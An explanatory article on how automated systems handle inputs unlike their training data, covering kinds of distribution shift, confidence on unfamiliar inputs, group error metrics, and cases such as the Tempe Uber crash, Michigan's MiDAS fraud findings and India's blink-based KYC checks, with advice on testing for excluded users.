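# Out-of-distribution behaviour of automated systems and its effects on fairness and trust

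## What an automated system does with a case it was not built for

Automated systems check identity photographs, transcribe speech, score benefit claims, answer questions and drive cars. Developers build and test them on one range of people and situations, and organisations then use them on others. Engineers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike those a system was built and tested on. Most systems still return an answer for such an input, in the same form as any other answer.

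On 18 March 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and that no sensor failed, but that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It repeatedly changed her label between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and never labelled her a pedestrian. Each new label erased the record of her earlier positions, so the software had to start predicting her path again, and for most of the time it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the neighbouring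 lane. It did not place her fully in the car's way until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added a one-second delay to emergency braking out of concern about false alarms, and this used up nearly all the remaining time.

Uber limited these tests to mapped routes other than highways, at speeds up to 45 mph, in any lighting but not in heavy rain or snow. Conditions on the night of the crash were within all of these limits. A system's intended conditions are the written range of people, inputs and settings for which its designers built and tested it. Uber's written conditions covered roads and weather but not what people do on roads.

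### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines test data as out-of-distribution (OOD) when the joint distribution P(X, Y), which describes how often each input X occurs with each outcome Y the system should predict, differs from the one in training. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies the term to single inputs that fall outside the region of the training data. Data can meet one definition without meeting the other. For example, a clinic's patients may become older on average without any one of them being unusual, and a very unusual patient can arrive when the patient population has not changed.

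The usual types come from splitting the joint distribution, either as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y), and asking which piece moved.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the right answer for any given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. The chapter also describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men and took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones, diet or exercise, but sick and healthy patients in real use would not have differed so clearly.

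Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, flu causes much the same fever and cough in July as in January, but a fever in January is much more likely to be flu. A symptom checker tuned in summer will therefore suggest flu too rarely in winter.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input now calls for a different answer. For example, Americans' names for soft drinks vary by region, and job titles and diagnostic criteria change over the years. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* notes that a new operating procedure in an emergency department can lead to different outcomes for patients who arrive in similar condition. Monitoring the inputs cannot catch concept shift. In the textbook's extreme case, all cats become "dogs" overnight while the pictures stay the same, and somebody would have to collect fresh labels to find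 the change.

*Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) calls a change in the mix of groups, P(A), demographic shift. Suppose a telephone line's speech recogniser transcribes 95 per cent of calls correctly from people with the local accent and 70 per cent from everyone else. With nine local callers in ten, its accuracy is 92.5 per cent. If the line starts serving the whole country and the split becomes even, accuracy falls to 82.5 per cent, although the recogniser works as well as before for each group. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* found differences between groups in hospital data, with patients' data differing more and more as age fell below 65 but showing no significant shift by sex.

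A change in the mix of groups can also look like concept shift. Jones and Glocker (2025) recast fairness problems as problems of distribution shift in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. They write P(Y|X) as the sum over groups a of P(Y|X, a)P(a|X), so the overall link between input and outcome is an average of the links within groups. Where those links differ, a new mix changes the average even if nothing has changed within any group. This is probably why the University of Pennsylvania's course notes *Distribution shift* treat changes over groups, time and place as largely separate from the question of which part of the distribution changed.

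In practice, several things often change at once. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. From three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to three weeks after, the share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. The number of alerts rose by 43 per cent, although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported too many. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and COVID-19 may also have changed what the same vital signs indicated. The study did not measure accuracy, so it shows that staff had more alerts to handle but not how many of the extra alerts were wrong.

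### Rare cases and wholly new ones

Statisticians correct for covariate shift by weighting each training example by p(x)/q(x), where p is how often such an input occurs in use and q is how often it occurred in training. If a group made up one in a thousand of the training examples but makes up one in fifty of the users, each example from that group would count twenty times. As q shrinks, the weight grows, and the system's behaviour towards many people comes to depend on a few examples. The method fails when a case is wholly new rather than rare, because q = 0 and there are no examples to weight.

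*Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) distinguishes three kinds of unfamiliar input: an irrelevant input, such as a shoe sent to an insect identifier; a novel class, such as an endangered insect missing from the training set; and a familiar class that looks different. The model has a correct label for a familiar insect in odd light but not for the endangered one. For new classes, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that the model should make no prediction. Much of the literature calls the arrival of new classes semantic shift, though some authors use that phrase for label shift or for a changed relationship between input and outcome.

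The line between familiar and new cases is less clear for people, because someone can belong to several groups that are well represented in the data and still have a combination of traits the system has not seen. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, point out that each added trait makes a combination rarer, and that ten or a hundred times more data may add only one more example of it.

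### Why an unfamiliar case gets a confident answer

The last step of an ordinary classifier turns the scores for its labels into probabilities that add up to one. A classifier with ten labels therefore divides all the probability among those ten, even when the picture shows something else. With two labels, the step is the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^-x), where x is the score in favour of "yes" and p is the probability of "yes". A score of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and 10 gives 0.99995.

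Suppose every case in training scored between −3 and 3. The builders can check whether cases near 2 really turn out "yes" about 88 per cent of the time, but they have no cases at 10. The formula still gives a chance of error there of about one in 22,000, because that figure depends on how far a case lies from the boundary between the answers, not on how many similar cases anyone has examined.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of neural networks can be almost certain of their answers on inputs far from the training data. These networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Such a classifier divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every label's score is a straight-line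 function of the input. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there the gap between the leading score and the others keeps growing, so confidence tends to 1. This holds for almost any starting input, provided no two labels have identical slopes in the region. Rejecting low-confidence answers therefore doesn't catch these cases.

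The theorem needs inputs that can grow without bound, but pixel brightness has a limit, so the measurements in the same paper matter at least as much. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, had an average confidence of 0.95 on photographs from the collection that were not used in training, and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers. An even guess would be 0.10. A confidence cut-off low enough to accept 95 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs also accepted 78 per cent of the house numbers. The problem varied a good deal, and a network trained on handwritten digits averaged only 0.49 on grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

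In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions often moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input. They tested eight datasets of images and text. They attribute the effect to unfamiliar inputs matching the patterns in the network's weights poorly, which weakens the signal from layer to layer until fixed terms learned in training largely determine the output. Exceptions included inputs deliberately altered to fool the network.

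This fits with the house numbers, where confidence fell, but not nearly far enough. If a lender approved 90 per cent of the applicants in the training data, a model drifting towards the average answer would give an applicant unlike any of them a probability of approval near 90 per cent, and a loan officer could easily mistake that average for an assessment of the person.

Only some model designs produce overconfident predictions on inputs far from their training data. Hein and colleagues proved that an older type, the radial basis function network, assigns nearly equal probability to each label on such inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class can prevent arbitrarily high confidence. But designers must also decide what the system does with an input it places in that class. Uber's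 software had a label for unknown objects and treated anything with that label as stationary.

A rule-based form visibly rejects a case it was not built for, whereas a classifier given the same details returns an ordinary-looking score. If the form's date field accepts only real dates, entering 31 February produces an error. If the surname is compulsory, a person with a single name cannot submit the form. The rejection may be quite unjust, but the applicant learns of it at once, and the organisation can count abandoned applications.

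Some systems reject people and also give them a misleading reason. The Star's *New Zealand passport robot tells applicant of Asian descent to open eyes* (2016) describes how the government's online photo checker rejected a picture of Richard Lee, a 22-year-old engineering student, because it registered his eyes as closed. They were plainly open. In EMTV's version of the story, a spokesman said that up to 20 per cent of online photographs fail for various reasons and that Lee had received "the generic error message". Lee could see that his photograph had been rejected, but the reason he was given did not help him take a better one.

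### Street-level algorithms

Alkhatib and Bernstein developed a theory about what happens when a rule is applied to a case that nobody foresaw. They start from the work of the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who argued from 1969 onwards that an institution's real policy is how its "street-level bureaucrats", such as police officers, teachers and judges, treat the people they deal with. An officer who never tickets drivers slightly over the speed limit has in effect raised it. A street-level bureaucrat can notice that a case is novel, ask what the rule is for, adjust their sense of where its boundary lies, and then decide.

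A street-level algorithm, one that makes decisions directly about people, applies the decision boundary it learned in training. People can correct its mistakes only afterwards, through an appeal, press attention or new training data, and sometimes after it has made hundreds of thousands of decisions.

Facebook's enforcement of its rule against nudity shows how human moderators and an automated system can treat new cases differently. After mothers protested in 2008 about the treatment of their breastfeeding photographs, the company allowed such pictures. Its moderators then had to decide whether the baby had to be feeding, and whether pictures of an older child or an adult being breastfed also counted. They debated the reasons and drew the boundary as new kinds of picture came in. The automated detector Facebook now uses sorts each picture by the boundary it already has.

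YouTube's filters labelled videos by transgender creators sexually explicit and cut off their advertising income. When creators removed only the word "transgender" from a title, the same video earned money normally. The filters also passed cartoons that showed Peppa Pig being tortured at a dentist's. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, automated checks compare a worker's answer with other workers' answers or with a stored correct one. These checks can't distinguish an original answer from a careless one, so the worker may go unpaid for either. Automated bail recommendations have the same problem with higher stakes, because a defendant's circumstances may include something relevant that no one thought to encode.

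The cases illustrate the theory well, but Alkhatib and Bernstein chose them for that purpose and do not count how often officials actually do better with novel cases. They grant that street-level officials have been agents of immense prejudice, and cite insurance guidelines that rated racially integrated neighbourhoods as inherently less safe. They also cite research suggesting that algorithmic bail decisions could cut jailing by 40 per cent with no rise in crime. A system could well outperform judges on most defendants but do worse on unusual ones, and its average performance would not reveal this.

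The analogy is weaker for systems that can reason about a case before deciding it. Alkhatib and Bernstein assumed in 2019 that an algorithm needs feedback or retraining before it can adjust, and acknowledged that things might improve if this changed. A language model can now write out what a policy is for, why a case does not fit it, and that a person should decide. Some of their theory still applies, because a model ordinarily retains nothing from one case to the next unless somebody stores it, whereas a teacher who waives a course requirement sets a precedent. Reasoning also helps little if the organisation has not authorised the model to depart from the rule or pass the case on.

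### Counting errors by group

An auditor counts results separately for each subgroup, a set of people who share a trait, to learn whether such errors affect some people more than others. Suppose a benefits agency uses a system to flag claims for investigation, and investigators later find out the truth about every claim.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Should be flagged | 200 | 50 |
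| Correctly flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Should not be flagged | 800 | 950 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Flag rate | 240/1,000 = 24% | 135/1,000 = 13.5% |
| True positive rate | 160/200 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 80/800 = 10% | 95/950 = 10% |
| False discovery rate | 80/240 = 33% | 95/135 = 70% |

The flag rate is the share of a group that the system marks for action. Equal flag rates are called demographic parity or statistical parity, and this system does not have them. The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who should not be flagged, and the true positive rate is the share flagged among people who should be. Both rates are the same in the two groups, so the system satisfies equalised odds. In the notation of *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts*, with the letters used here, this condition is P(flag | A = 1, Y = y) = P(flag | A = 2,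 Y = y) for each true outcome y.

The false discovery rate, which is easily confused with the false positive rate, is the share of flagged people who should not have been flagged. An honest claimant is equally likely to be flagged in either group, but an investigator who opens a flagged file from group 2 will usually find nothing wrong. Calibration, the agreement between a stated probability and how often the event happens, also fails here. If the system attaches "67 per cent" to every flag, that is right for group 1, where 160 of 240 flags were correct, but far too high for group 2, where 40 of 135 were.

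All these differences come only from the share of people who should be flagged, which is 20 per cent in group 1 and 5 per cent in group 2. Moving the system from group 1 to group 2 is pure label shift. An agency that tuned the system on group 1 and monitored only the false positive rate would see no change, even though most of its accusations had become false.

An auditor can read the flag rate off the system's log. The other measures require a record of the correct answers, which may be worse for some groups than for others. In one of Jones and Glocker's medical examples, a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports, and the quality of the extracted diagnoses depends on the language of the report.

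### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while reliance is acting on its output or using it. The operator in the Tempe car relied on the automated system. She looked down towards her phone for an extended period before the crash and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and faulted Uber for lacking adequate measures against it. This account is based on her behaviour, not her opinion of the software.

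Richard Lee considered facial recognition "relatively new and unsophisticated" and held no grudge when the passport checker failed. YouTube creators who had lost advertising income began asking audiences to support them through Patreon, a separate payment service. Alkhatib and Bernstein compare this to Lipsky's observation that people work around officials they no longer trust. Mechanical Turk workers warn one another about requesters who reject good work, but they are less able to leave the platform, which is a crucial source of income for many of them.

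## How people are treated unfairly or without dignity when this happens

When an automated system mishandles an unfamiliar case, a person can lose a bank account or a benefit, or be delayed for an afternoon at an airport. People usually know what happened to them but not why, so a working classification of these harms is easiest to apply if it starts with the effect on the person and then looks for the cause.

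Each cause needs a different fix. If the input is unfamiliar, more varied training examples may help. If the rule is bad, the system may process the input correctly and still give the wrong result, so somebody has to change the rule. If the labels are biased, the model repeats the wrong or prejudiced answers it learned from, and training it on more records of the same kind only makes it more likely to do so.

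| What happens to the person | Documented case | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shut out of a service | A bank's identity check required an acid attack survivor to blink | Bad rule |
| Wrongly accused | Michigan's unemployment system found fraud in tens of thousands of honest claims | Bad rule |
| Given a worse service | Speech recognisers made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers | Unfamiliar input |
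| Labelled as something they are not | A social media platform marked a skin condition as unsuitable for under-18s | Unfamiliar input or biased labels; not known which |
| Answered in a way that ignores their circumstances | A phone kept telling a user with a small, receding jaw to raise their chin | Unfamiliar input |

One failure can harm a person in several of these ways at once, as when an identity check rejects someone's real face as fake and they lose a job.

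### Shut out of a service

In July 2023 Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, went to a branch of ICICI Bank in India to open an account. According to NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC*, she could not complete the digital identity check because the staff insisted that she blink. Indian banks and telephone companies must verify their customers' identities, a process called Know Your Customer (KYC), and some do this with a live photograph. The blink is a liveness check, meant to show that the camera is pointing at a living person and not a picture.

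The rule that a customer must blink was at fault in Prasun's case. Her case was out-of-distribution, since the designers had not planned for a customer like her, but a better blink detector trained on thousands of scarred faces would still have rejected her. Blinking is strong evidence of a living customer, but not blinking is much weaker evidence of a photograph, because some people cannot blink, and it is no evidence at all when the customer is standing at the counter.

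Prasun and other survivors petitioned the Supreme Court of India, which heard their case with one about blindness. In *Pragya Prasun & Ors. versus Union of India & Ors* (Supreme Court of India, 2025), Justices Pardiwala and Mahadevan decided both petitions on 30 April 2025. They held that inaccessible KYC procedures violated both India's 2016 disability law and the right to life and liberty under Article 21 of the constitution. In *Access Denied?*, Simte (2025) counts twenty directions in the judgment, including one that institutions accept thumb impressions as signatures.

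Verdictum's *Supreme Court Issues Directions For Making Process Of Digital KYC Accessible* quotes several of the court's other directions. The court told the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, to issue guidelines on ways to check liveness other than blinking. It ordered that paper-based checks continue, that certified professionals regularly audit the systems for accessibility, and that blind people take part in testing new apps and features. It also told the central bank to clarify that banks may use a video-based procedure whose rules do not require a blink. The rules therefore already allowed an alternative, but a customer could benefit only if the staff knew about it and offered it.

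In *Compliance with Hon'ble Supreme Court Order dated April 30, 2025* (2025), issued on 14 August 2025, the Reserve Bank of India told banks and other financial firms to comply with the order. In an amendment to its KYC rules on the same day, the Reserve Bank of India (2025) added that a liveness check must not exclude people with special needs. The amendment also says that no one may reject an application without "application of mind", an Indian legal phrase for considering the case, and that the officer must record the reason. It does not name a substitute for blinking in liveness checks, so each bank still has to find one.

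The judgment does not directly cover other people whose bodies do not fit the checks. Simte mentions people who lose rations, pensions or wages from public employment schemes because manual labour has worn away their fingerprints or because, in older age, their irises no longer scan. The India Forum's *Rights in the Aadhaar Machine* (2025) adds restricted mobility to the conditions that existing checks fail to accommodate.

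Similar problems occur at airports. Face Equality International's *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* reports a 2024 survey of people with conditions such as scars, birthmarks and facial paralysis. Among respondents who had tried passport e-gates, which compare a traveller's face with the passport photograph, 12 per cent said the gates had never worked for them, 23 per cent said they worked occasionally and 23 per cent said they worked sometimes. Only 27 per cent said the gates always worked. For banking apps that check faces, 14 per cent said the technology never worked and 21 per cent said it worked every time.

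These percentages come from 60 people, so the 12 per cent is at most seven travellers. The organisation recruited respondents through its own social media channels and those of its members, and people who had had trouble were probably keener to reply. It did not survey people without facial differences for comparison, and respondents often couldn't tell whether a gate had failed to read their face or had broken down. The survey is therefore much better evidence of what these failures are like than of how common they are.

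Unfamiliar input is the most likely cause of the problems at passport gates, though the survey could not confirm this. People whose condition changes how their face moves seemed to have trouble more often, possibly because of liveness checks or because it is difficult to match pictures of the same moving face. Some people's faces also change after their passport photograph is taken. One respondent with a progressive condition was glad to have travelled mostly on newer passports, because they expected the gates to work less well as the photograph aged.

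A bank locked one respondent out of an account, and its head office had to switch off the face check. Another respondent's job offer depended on a criminal-record check, but the identity apps did not accept the applicant's face as real.

### Wrongly accused

Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud from October 2013. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes the pressure behind the system. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had collected no fraud penalties for over three years.

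The system compared each claimant's benefits with the wages that employers reported for the quarter. The agency asked employers to break the wages down by week. If an employer did not, an "income-spreading" formula divided the quarter's pay equally among its 13 weeks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. If a warehouse worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job, and truthfully claimed benefits for the other eight, the formula would assign $500 to every week. The file would then show $4,000 of earnings in weeks for which the worker had reported none.

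MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to a further opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, it asked for a reply within ten days and offered multiple-choice answers, some of which automatically led to a finding of fraud. The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) records that failing to return the form also led to a fraud finding. Claimants who had moved house or no longer checked an old account could therefore be found to have committed fraud without knowing about the questionnaire. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015.

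Two years later the agency finished reviewing the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

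The 85 per cent figure is a false discovery rate, meaning the share of fraud findings that were wrong. The false positive rate is unknown, because calculating it would require the number of honest claims that MiDAS did not flag. Carr cites an error rate of 93 per cent, but that figure dates from January 2017, before the agency had completed its review.

In all, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings. Both Carr and Michigan Public (2022) put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. That figure is approximate because one person could have several cases, and because in May 2017 the agency used the same number for everyone under review, including people whose findings it later upheld.

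The state garnished accused claimants' wages and seized their tax refunds, and some claimants lost their homes or went bankrupt. One man told Michigan Public that he worked 12-hour days, including overtime, once the state began taking money from his pay. In 2017 the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people (WKAR, 2017) and began refunding $20.8 million. It resisted paying further damages until it lost in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a class action over the right to due process. The state announced final approval of a $20 million settlement in *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (State of Michigan, 2024), which Carr says covers about 3,000 people.

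The formula assumed that people earned wages evenly across each quarter. But people who claim unemployment benefit have usually just lost a job, often partway through a quarter, so uneven earnings are very common in their files. Unfamiliar inputs therefore do not explain most of this unfair treatment. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which covers cases with some staff involvement, averaged wages account for 72 per cent of the 6,872 reversals up to May 2017. The US Department of Labor later disallowed wage averaging.

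The agency gave a different main reason for the reversals across the whole review. It said that most of the people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. This is also a fault in the rule, because an overpayment alone does not establish fraud, which requires intent, and MiDAS had little evidence about intent beyond a ticked box or an unreturned form.

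The data may also have been faulty. Government Technology reported that officials would neither confirm nor deny that something went wrong when the agency moved records from its 30-year-old mainframe into MiDAS.

Biased labels could still enter training data later. If someone trained a new fraud model on the unappealed findings from those years, about 70 per cent of its "fraud" examples would be cases the agency later reversed. The model could reproduce those records very accurately and still be wrong about most of the people it flagged.

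### Worse service, false labels and useless instructions

Many people can reach a service, but it works badly for them. The usual measure of error in speech recognition is the word error rate, (S + D + I)/N, where S, D and I are the numbers of words the software substitutes, drops and adds, and N is the number of words spoken. Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The average word error rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers.

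The gap remained when the researchers compared Black and white speakers saying identical short phrases. This suggests that pronunciation and rhythm caused the difficulty more than vocabulary or grammar did. The researchers suspected that the companies had trained their systems on too few recordings of Black speakers. This is the clearest case here of harm from unfamiliar inputs, though the figures are out of date because they describe products from 2020 or earlier.

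An average word error rate also doesn't show how much each error matters. If a patient says "cancel my Tuesday appointment", the rate is 25 per cent whether the software drops "my" or "cancel". The clinic still understands the request without "my", but without "cancel" it keeps an appointment that the patient won't attend. The patient has to notice the error and then correct the transcript or call again. This extra work is part of the worse service, apart from any psychological effect.

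The facial difference survey found a similar pattern in apps that sort photographs by person. Only 25 per cent of users said these worked every time for their face, while 43 per cent said "sometimes". One user's app had split them into about five different people, which they attributed partly to changes of haircut. But another found that the app recognised their face more reliably than other people's, probably because of a birthmark. A rare feature can make a face easier to identify, so rarity alone does not predict who will get worse service.

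Some false labels are trivial and others are insulting. A program that turns facial gestures into game controls detected several slight gestures in one respondent's resting face, including a partly closed eye. Among people who had tried to upload pictures of their faces to social media, 32 per cent had difficulties, and some platforms had added content warnings. One picture carried a warning that the skin condition was not for children under 18.

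Such a warning could have two different causes, which the user cannot tell apart. The moderation software may have had few examples of the condition and matched it to the nearest thing it knew, such as an injury. Or the people who labelled its training pictures may have marked scars and skin conditions as disturbing, and the software learned to do the same. Adding more pictures would help only in the first case. In the second, the company would have to change its instructions to the labellers and have them relabel the old pictures.

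Some systems respond to a person's difficulty with advice that the person cannot follow. When a respondent with a small, receding jaw set up face recognition on a new phone, it repeatedly told them to tilt their head and raise their chin. They eventually gave up and used a thumbprint. People with permanent swelling around one eye described passport photo booths that told them to open their eyes. Richard Lee had the same experience with New Zealand's passport checker. In each case the software gave a reason from a short list of possible problems with a photograph, all of which a user could correct.

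The check fails because the face is unlike those in the system's training data, but the wording of the message is also at fault. "We could not check this photograph" would have been true, and it would not have sent anyone back to try something impossible.

### What makes treatment undignified

Inaccuracy and indignity often occur together, but either can occur without the other. When a phone fails to recognise its owner in the dark and asks for a code, it is inaccurate, but the failure demeans nobody because it happens to everyone and the code works at once. The blink check was demeaning in Prasun's case, though it may well have been accurate, since she did not blink.

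In *The Decent Society* (1996), the philosopher Avishai Margalit defines a decent society as one whose institutions do not humiliate people. He defines humiliation as any behaviour or condition that gives a person a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured. This definition can apply to the use of software, even though software has no attitude towards the people it processes, because conditions can also humiliate if people are responsible for them. A bank, for example, is responsible for the automated check it chooses to use.

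The definition is also based on whether people have good reason to object to their treatment, rather than on how they feel about it. Lee held no grudge about his passport photograph, but others in his position might still have had good reason to mind. A customer may also feel humiliated by a reasonable request for a second document. Four features of the cases above seem to give people good reason to object.

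The plainest case is a system failing to recognise a person. One survey respondent said they could not open a bank account because the app "would not approve that I was human". Nobody at the bank believed the respondent wasn't human, but the bank had made being human a condition of service and then told them they had not met it.

People may also have to prove an obvious fact. Prasun had to prove to the staff she was talking to that she was alive. Michigan claimants who had not worked in certain weeks had to prove it, and the best proof was a weekly wage record held by a former employer. The agency itself found it difficult to get these records from employers. In both cases, the institution was uncertain about the facts and made the person least able to resolve that uncertainty responsible for doing so.

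A third feature is having to imitate someone else. Telling a person to open their eyes or lift their chin amounts to asking for a different face. One respondent, who covers birthmarks with make-up, said that their phone does not recognise them without it. Callers who put on another accent so that a speech recogniser can process their words are in a similar position. Adapting to a machine becomes degrading when the system works for other people as they are, but works for this person only if they hide or suppress something that belongs to them. Common adjustments, such as speaking slowly or holding still, are not degrading.

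Finally, people may have nobody to speak to about a system's mistake. Anyone can make a mistake, but leaving a complaint about it unanswered is a refusal to listen. One respondent could not register with an online medical service because its software failed to match their face to their identity photograph. They found "no human being to help me", sent a support request and gave up. In Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015), critics of MiDAS blamed the lack of human interaction for ruining lives.

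The Indian judgment treats dignity in a more practical way. The court spoke of "a life of dignity, autonomy and equal participation in public life", and was concerned that people need digital identification to work, learn, bank and receive public services. Simte reads the judgment as changing access to identification from a matter of administrative convenience to one of equal citizenship. On that view, a rejection that leaves someone unable to open an account offends their dignity, however politely they are treated.

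### Human officials do this too

Officials mistreated people with unusual cases long before they had computers, and staff share some of the blame in the cases described here. Staff at the ICICI branch insisted on the blink. Michigan's investigators took part in thousands of fraud findings that the agency later reversed. In the year to September 2016, after automatic fraud decisions had stopped, administrative law judges reversed or modified the agency's decisions in 41 per cent of cases. One traveller in the facial difference survey dreaded an e-gate failing mainly because the border officer would probably comment on their face or ask what had happened to it.

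Investigators seem to have reduced errors in Michigan, where the agency reversed 44 per cent of the findings they handled and 85 per cent of those the computer made alone. But the agency did not assign cases at random, and those it sent to investigators may have been stronger from the start. The investigators also used the same averaged wages as the computer, so even careful ones could reach wrong findings.

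One difference between automated and human error is scale. MiDAS made more than 40,000 fraud findings without an investigator in about 22 months, or roughly 1,800 a month. An official who misunderstood the wage rule could have harmed only the people whose files they handled, and a colleague might have noticed the mistake.

The consistency of automated systems can also shut unusual customers out entirely. Suppose clerks at five banks would each turn away such a customer with a probability of 30 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is 0.3^5, or about one in 400, so a customer who tries every bank will almost certainly be accepted by one. If all five banks buy the same automated identity check, a customer whom it rejects once may be rejected everywhere. Real clerks' decisions do vary, although they are never fully independent because clerks share prejudices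 and rulebooks.

The same consistency makes software easier to correct. Once Michigan knew that averaged wages were unreliable, it could look for every finding based on them, and it stopped automatic fraud decisions all at once. An agency cannot remove a prejudice from several hundred officials all at once. Consistency is therefore an advantage of software if somebody checks the results, but Michigan's agency issued more than 40,000 findings before it completed such a check.

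The chance to explain is probably the most important difference. Of the decisions with staff involvement that Michigan had reversed by May 2017, 15 per cent were reversed after the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new. A multiple-choice form has no place for a fact that its designers did not foresee, but a person can tell that fact to an official. The official must also be free to act on it. Prasun could explain herself to the bank's staff, who could see her face, but they still asked her to blink.

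## Finding the people and situations the design left out

Prasun's bank could have learned of the problem with its blink check before launch by asking one person who cannot blink to try it. To find such people, the team first compares the written conditions the system is intended for with the people who will use it. The team then works with those affected to list who and what is missing, recruits the missing people for tests, and counts every stage at which they can fail. Some situations turn up only in use, so the search has to continue after launch.

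### Writing down the intended conditions

California requires companies that run driverless cars to state the conditions the cars are intended to drive in, which its rules call the operational design domain. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing by Alphabet's self-driving company, reproduces the version of Waymo's conditions that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025. That version covers freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks, at every speed limit and all hours, in rain and fog but not when snow or ice is widespread on the road. It has no entry for roadworks or for police officers directing traffic, and both later caused trouble. The Tempe crash exposed a similar gap in Uber's conditions.

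For a public service, the most useful conditions describe what a person must have and be able to do. Suppose a bank plans to check new customers' identities with a phone camera. The condition "adults opening an account" appears to exclude almost nobody. A fuller condition would require them to hold a passport or driving licence, own a phone with a working front camera, see the screen well enough to centre their face in an oval, hold still for three seconds, and finish within two minutes. Most readers can think of somebody who would fail one of these requirements. The designers may have excluded these people without ever deciding to, through choices such as the oval and the time limit.

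The conditions should also cover the surroundings, such as poor light, a weak connection or a relative holding the phone.

### Finding and recruiting the missing people

To compare the conditions with real users, the bank needs figures that the system has not filtered. Customers of its existing app are a poor guide because they all managed to use an app. Branch records, paper applications and census figures are better. In *Usability of Biometric Authentication Methods for Citizens with Disabilities*, ten Brink and Scollan (2019) put the share of American adults with a disability at one in five and expected the number to grow as the population ages. If the bank's test panel of 500 includes ten disabled people, that group makes up 2 per cent of the panel but perhaps 20 per cent of the bank's customers.

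A panel that matches the overall share of disabled people could include 100 of them and still have nobody who is blind. This matters because blindness, deafness and a hand tremor cause trouble at different steps of a camera check.

People with the relevant experience can greatly improve the list. A blind customer might ask how they will know that the phone has taken the picture. A carer might ask whether they may hold the phone, and what happens if the camera finds the carer's face first. The British Standards Institution's *Guide on designing accessible and inclusive biometric systems* notes that buyers often require systems to be inclusive and to provide for exceptions. It covers fingers, faces, irises, signatures, veins, hand shape and voices. For each, a team can ask who lacks the feature, and who has it but cannot present it to a sensor.

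Staff know about unusual situations too. According to Waymo's filing, the trained drivers who sit behind the wheel on some trips are more likely to take over in atypical traffic. Their takeovers provide a ready list of situations to test. But a team that judges the software only on the stretches it drove by itself leaves many of these situations out of the results.

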